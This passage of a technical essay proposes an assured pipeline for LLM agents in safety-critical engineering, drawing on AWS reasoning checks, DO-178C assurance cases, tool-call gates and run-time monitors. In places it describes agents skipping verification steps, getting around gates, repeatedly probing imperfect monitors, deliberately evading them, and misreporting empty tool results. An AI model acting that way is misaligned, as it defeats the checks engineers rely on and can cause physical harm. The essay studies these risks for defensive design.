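1. The company uploads a document containing its rules, and language models turn it into formal rules and variables.
2. The service produces a "fidelity report", which scores how well the rules cover and match the document and links each rule to the passage it came from. The company reviews both.
3. The company tests the rules on generated scenarios and on sample questions and answers, then saves a fixed version.
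4. When the chatbot answers a customer, several language models translate the exchange into logic, and the service checks it against the rules.

According to *VERAFI* (2025), the method behind AWS's Automated Reasoning checks also gives each formal rule a plain-language version. Since November 2025, the service has been able to generate sample questions and answers (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025).

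The company can review the translation of its policy in advance, but the translation of each customer exchange is new, and normally nobody reviews it. The service can report that a translation is ambiguous, but it doesn't block answers, so the company's software has to handle each result.

A result of "valid" covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service might return "valid".

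AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" when the service became generally available in August 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still advertised "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026.

Taken literally, the figure measures how well the service recognises correct answers, and "up to" makes it a best case rather than an average. It doesn't measure the share of policy rules that the service translates faithfully, or the share of "valid" results that are right. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the service approves 99% of the correct ones, or 891. It could also approve any number of the wrong ones. If it approved 30 wrong answers, about 3% of the approved answers would be wrong, and if it approved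 all 100, about 10% would be.

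## What would an assured agent pipeline look like?

Each check described so far covers one part of the path from a request to an answer. To rely on the answer, an engineer needs an argument that connects these checks and shows where they leave gaps. Safety engineers call this argument an assurance case.

### The parts of an assurance case

Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, worked out the assurance cases implied by DO-178C and its companion on tools, DO-330. They use these terms:

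- **Conclusion:** the statement that the case tries to establish.
- **Premises:** the statements that support the conclusion. At the bottom of the case, they rest on evidence such as test results.
- **Warrant:** the reason why the premises are enough to establish the conclusion.
- **Assumptions:** statements that the case relies on but doesn't argue for.
- **Confidence argument:** a separate argument that the evidence deserves to be believed.

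For a TQL-5 tool, the conclusion is that the tool performs its intended function, with enough confidence for that level. The premises are the qualification steps described earlier, from planning to validation. The confidence argument covers configuration management, quality assurance and communication with the certification authority.

Writing the cases out exposed two weaknesses in DO-178C. The standard treats correct software as safe software, which works only because a separate process analyses hazards and supplies the requirements. If a requirement doesn't account for a hazard, a team can follow the standard and correctly implement a bad requirement. The standard also rarely explains why its objectives are sufficient, so many of Holloway and Graydon's warrants just state that meeting the objectives is enough.

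An agent pipeline would share the first weakness but could do better on the second, because Huang and Deng's lemma about faithful formulas proves part of the warrant.

Assurance cases, tool qualification, certificate checkers and run-time monitors are established engineering methods. The following design is a proposal for combining them around an agent, and no certification authority has approved it.

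### The valve rule from request to answer

The engineer again asks that the valve be allowed open while the pump is running only in maintenance mode. The agent rewrites the request in a restricted language, a small set of sentence patterns with one exact meaning each. The result should be "In normal operation, the valve is never open while the pump is running." Once the engineer approves this sentence, a conventional parser, not the language model, turns it into a formula. The model is still useful because it lets the engineer write the request freely.

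Before the engineer sees the agent's sentence, a program lists the eight combinations of valve, pump and mode so that the engineer can mark which to forbid. The engineer marks only the combination of open valve, running pump and normal operation. Suppose the agent has misread the request and written "In maintenance mode, the pump is always running while the valve is open." That sentence forbids a different combination, so the program rejects it. The engineer's choices determine the whole rule if no signal besides these three matters. With many more signals, there would be too many combinations for the engineer to judge more than a selection of them.

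A second parser, written by different people, translates the approved sentence into a formula, and a solver checks that the two formulas are equivalent. The verifier then checks the controller's code against the formula and issues a certificate, which a small checker validates. A short program computes the conclusion from the verdict, and the agent may add an explanation that the display marks as unverified.

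| Step | Claim | Evidence | Leftover risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | The sentence says what the engineer means | The engineer's choices and signed approval | The engineer overlooks an error or forgets a condition | Engineer responsible for the requirement |
| Restricted language | Every sentence has one meaning | Written grammar, list of signals, tests of every pattern | A name refers to the wrong signal | Team that maintains the language |
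| Independent check | The formula matches the sentence | Proof that both parsers' formulas are equivalent | Both parsers share a mistake | Verification engineer who wrote neither parser |
| Certifying tool | The verifier checked this code against this formula | Log that identifies the exact versions of both | The verifier misreads the code or times out | Verification team |
| Small checker | The certificate proves the verdict | Qualification of the checker, and a certificate without gaps | The checker has a bug | Tool qualification lead |
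| Computed conclusion | The printed result follows from the verdict | Tests of every possible verdict, including "undecided" | The program attaches the result to the wrong rule | Pipeline software team |
| Marked free text | Readers can tell the result from the explanation | Fixed layout that the agent can't change, tested with users | Readers rely on the explanation anyway | Manager of the service |

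A person or team, not the agent, has to be responsible for each of these risks. The agent can still draft sentences, choose a verifier and suggest invariants. A bad choice of verifier or invariant wastes time, but it can't make the checker accept a false proof.

### What the result can claim

The engineer would like to know that the plant is safe. The case supports something weaker, which the program could print like this:

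"Build 214 of the controller meets rule 7 in every run, so in normal operation the valve is never open while the pump is running. This result depends on the attached signal definitions and hardware assumptions."

What the proof guarantees depends on what its terms refer to. If "open" refers to the command that the controller sends to the valve, a valve that sticks open can break the rule in the real plant while the proof remains valid. Someone also has to decide whether rule 7 and the other rules are enough to make the plant safe. DO-178C relies on a separate safety process for that decision.

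If the verifier finds a violation, the program prints the counterexample instead. If the verifier times out, the program prints "undecided". In both cases the agent can investigate, but it can't change the printed result.

### Reviewers who approve without reading

The case depends heavily on the engineer's approval, and people often approve things without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed a coding agent's commands before it ran them. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

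The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' reviews to the classifier would have helped little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". The fatigue may depend on what people have to approve. Claude Code's users accept 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans may need more changes, but the difference suggests that a pipeline should ask for a few important approvals rather than many small ones.

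Even attentive people find formal rules hard to judge. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a set of rules guaranteed that a team would win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to accept the rules, and were usually right when the rules were valid but usually wrong when the rules allowed the team to lose. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

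Participants preferred English words to the symbols, but the change made no significant difference to accuracy, so a plain-language version of a formula is not enough to make a review reliable. The task was harder than approving the valve rule, because participants had to consider every plan the rules allowed. But Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), whose participants had studied or worked with the logic.

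Siu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting people choose between several specifications and showing examples of the behaviour each one allows. Asking the engineer to judge the valve's combinations before seeing a proposed rule has a similar purpose, since the engineer has no rule to agree with.

A team can also measure how often its reviewers catch errors by occasionally submitting rules it knows are wrong. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 rules and misreads 50 of them. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors leave 10 wrong rules, while reviewers who catch 13.6% leave about 43. A better verifier would not change either number. The measured rate belongs in the confidence argument, but is useful only if the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones.

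### Enforcing rules at the tool boundary

The design fails if the agent can skip a step, for example by sending its own formula straight to the verifier and presenting the result as approved. A gate (a program between the agent and its tools) can prevent this, unlike an instruction in the prompt, which the agent may ignore.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering simulations and other high-stakes work that divides authority in this way. Language models translate a person's request into a structured internal language. A validated physics solver or similar program makes the decision, a rules engine can veto any consequential action, and a person can override the system. In tests on 100 unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the workflow raised the share of simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%. This is the developers' own result,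 and it doesn't measure how faithfully the language model translates requests.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to each tool. A precondition must hold before the agent can call the tool, and a postcondition must hold before the result enters a store of trusted facts. If the result fails the postcondition, the system discards it and tries another tool.

Liu and colleagues tested this on tasks involving navigation, software repositories and financial analysis. These are the average success rates with GPT-5.2:

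| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5% |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2% |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6% |
| Best competing method | 51.5% |

The contracts rejected 29.4% of tool calls. The most common reasons were values the model had made up (8.4% of calls) and empty results the tool had reported as successful (6.3%). Catching empty results is especially useful because agents often misreport them.

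Liu and colleagues also sketch a proof that the trusted store stays consistent if every contract is sound. But they don't say who wrote or checked the contracts, and no contract covers the agent's final answer. Their example contracts mostly test the format of a result. In one, a video search passes if every result has a title and a link, so a list of cooking videos would pass even if the user had asked for videos about machine learning. In another, a weather report fails because it lacks the humidity, although the user only asked what the weather was like.

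If the contract for the valve required only a well-formed formula, the agent's misreading would satisfy it. A better precondition would require that the parser had produced the formula from a sentence the engineer had approved. The postcondition would require that the checker had accepted a certificate for exactly that formula and that build of the controller.

### A solver as the gate

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) used the solver Z3 to enforce an airline's rules on a customer service agent. The 1,242-word policy covered matters such as cancellations and compensation. Before each tool call that the policy restricted, a language model extracted the relevant facts from the conversation, and Z3 checked whether the call was compatible with the rules. If it wasn't, the system blocked it and showed the agent which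 rules the call conflicted with. The agent could then revise its plan up to three times.

Winston and colleagues ran 50 tasks four times each. With the gate, 29% of the agent's calls that changed data were invalid, compared with about half without it. The agent also made fewer correct calls with the gate, and its overall success rate improved only slightly. Its results were more consistent, though. The chance of succeeding in all four runs was 26% lower than the chance of succeeding in one, compared with 40% lower without the gate.

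A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers corrected them. Their attempts to automate the whole translation show why this was necessary:

- Asking a language model for the rules directly produced code with syntax errors and incomplete rules.
- Letting the model repair its code in response to Z3's errors produced valid code that omitted many essential rules.
- AWS's Automated Reasoning tool covered about 95% of the policy, according to a language model judge, but many rules were too weak. One rule allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but didn't forbid later ones.

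The researchers then added their own instructions to the AWS tool and edited the output by hand. They found some of the weak rules by running the benchmark and fixing the problems it revealed. The 29% may therefore be lower than the rate on a new policy that nobody has tuned this way.

Another weakness is that the gate allows a call if the Z3 solver finds some combination of values for the unknown facts that would comply with the policy. Suppose an agent tries to open the valve while the pump is running, and the gate doesn't know which mode the plant is in. The request would comply in maintenance mode, so Z3 returns "satisfiable" and the gate opens the valve. A safety gate should instead block the call if any possible value would break the policy.

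Winston and colleagues limit this problem by listing the facts the gate needs for each tool, but a language model still supplies those facts and may get them wrong. A gate for the valve should read the mode from the plant's signal, not from the agent's conversation.

### When the agent controls a running plant

Engineers can't approve every movement of a valve, but they can approve a rule in advance. For complex controllers that they can't fully verify, control engineers use run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a safety filter between the main controller and the plant. Engineers design the filter separately from the main controller, and it monitors the plant and intervenes when necessary.

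*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common version, the Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller normally runs the system, a simple controller can keep it safe, and a monitor switches between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. The simple controller can do less than the untrusted one because, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only needs a simple, verified way to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

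For the valve, the agent would be the untrusted controller. The monitor would check the pump and the mode, and the safe controller would close the valve. If the valve takes five seconds to close and the plant can leave maintenance mode instantly, closing the valve after the mode change would be too late, so the monitor would have to delay the change or stop the pump first. The engineer must also check that closing the valve doesn't break the plant's other rules, since it could cut off cooling water.

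Some monitors adjust a command instead of switching controllers. If the valve could open partway, such a monitor might reduce a request for 80% open to the largest safe opening.

### Replacing the model without repeating the safety argument

Run-time assurance is attractive for language models because companies update them so often. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when a team can replace the model without repeating the safety argument. Their result requires three things:

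- The monitor determines a set of acceptable actions, and with high probability every action in the set is safe.
- The model can act only through the monitor.
- Engineers have shown in advance that the fallback is safe whenever the monitor may need it.

If the monitor tests each proposed action separately, repeated attempts can get an unsafe action past an imperfect test, just as they can get an unfaithful formula past a verifier. If each test independently has a 5% chance of accepting an unsafe action, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals will get through. If the monitor instead works out the set of acceptable actions first, repeated proposals can't change that set. When the pump is running in normal operation, the set for the valve contains only "closed", however many times the agent asks to open it.

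If the monitor uses a fixed calculation with no randomness, Wan and colleagues prove that

P(violation) ≤ Γ + η

Here Γ is the chance that the plant's true state ever falls outside the monitor's estimated range, and η is the risk that remains after the advance safety analysis. If Γ is 0.1% and η is 0.05%, the chance of a violation during the run is at most 0.15% for any model, even one that deliberately tries to evade the monitor.

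The monitor still depends on its sensors. Suppose it must almost never open the valve in normal operation, but should usually open it on request in maintenance mode. Let α be the chance that it wrongly permits opening in normal operation, and β the chance that it wrongly refuses in maintenance mode. Let δ measure how well the sensors distinguish the two modes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that

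α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.1 and the engineer requires α to be at most 0.01, then β is at least 0.89, so the monitor would have to refuse at least 89% of legitimate requests. The engineer can avoid this limit with a more reliable mode switch, but not with better software.

Monitors work best when a program can measure what counts as unsafe. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar check, a gate, to agents that change cloud infrastructure. The gate can enforce an approval procedure, but judgments about whether a change matches what the user intended remain probabilistic.

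### What to recheck after a change

Wan and colleagues' result applies to an automatic monitor, so it doesn't fully carry over to the design for the valve rule, where an engineer is part of the gate. A new model might make fewer mistakes but write wrong sentences that sound more convincing. The rate at which reviewers caught the old model's errors would then no longer apply.

The following change rules extend DO-330's principle that a team must reassess its evidence when a tool, its environment or its use changes. They are part of the proposal, not an existing standard.

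| What changes | What the team can keep | What the team must recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Approved rules, parsers, checker, existing proofs | How often the agent misreads requests and how often reviewers notice |
| Prompt | The same | The same, on a new sample of requests |
| Agent's tools or permissions | Approved rules and existing proofs | Whether the agent can get around the gate |
| Verifier | Approved rules and checker | Whether it still issues complete certificates and reads the code correctly |
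| Parser or restricted language | Sentences whose meaning hasn't changed | The parser's tests, every formula that differs, and the proofs that used it |
| Checker | Approved rules | The checker's qualification, and every certificate that the project still relies on |
| Controller code | Approved rules and tools | Every proof that depends on the changed code |
| Use of the result | Only evidence that still fits the new use | The tool classification and the whole assurance case |

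The last row is easy to overlook because it can apply even when no software changes. For example, it applies if the team starts skipping tests because of a proof or lets the pipeline control the valve directly.

A team that uses a model through an online service also needs to know when the provider updates the model. A program can send it the same requests every day and alert the team if the answers change, although this won't reveal every difference.

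### Cost, flexibility and questions without formulas

This design takes more work than asking an agent and reading its answer. If a project has 200 rules and two people each spend 15 minutes reviewing every rule, the reviews take 100 person-hours, on top of building the parsers and qualifying the checker. Certificates also add computing time. But the engineers approve each rule only once, and the verifier can then recheck the code after every change.

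Most uses don't justify the effort of building the full design. Someone who uses a solver for a weekend schedule can look at the schedule and try again if it's wrong. The full design makes sense where an error could cause serious harm and nobody would otherwise notice it. For less critical work, a team could keep the parts that take the least effort: a conclusion computed from the verdict, an "undecided" result for timeouts, and a display of the exact rule that the verifier checked.

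The restricted language also makes the agent less flexible. An engineer who writes "close the valve soon after the pump stops" can't get a verified answer until someone decides how soon. That delay is useful, because the verifier needs a number and the agent would otherwise have to invent one. Other requests will be clear but won't fit any existing pattern. The team can add patterns, but each one needs a definition, support in both parsers and new tests.

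The agent can still answer requests outside the language if the display marks those answers as unverified. If most answers carry that mark, users may stop attending to it, much as Anthropic's testers did with permission prompts. The team should therefore track how many requests fall outside the language.

Some questions have no suitable formula. The answer to "Is the plant ready to start?" may depend on whether a seal looks worn or whether the night shift has enough experienced staff. An agent can divide such a question into parts and send the valve rule to the verifier, but a person has to inspect the seal and judge the staffing. The display should list the seal and staffing checks as unresolved, so that a proof about the valve doesn't look like permission to start the plant.
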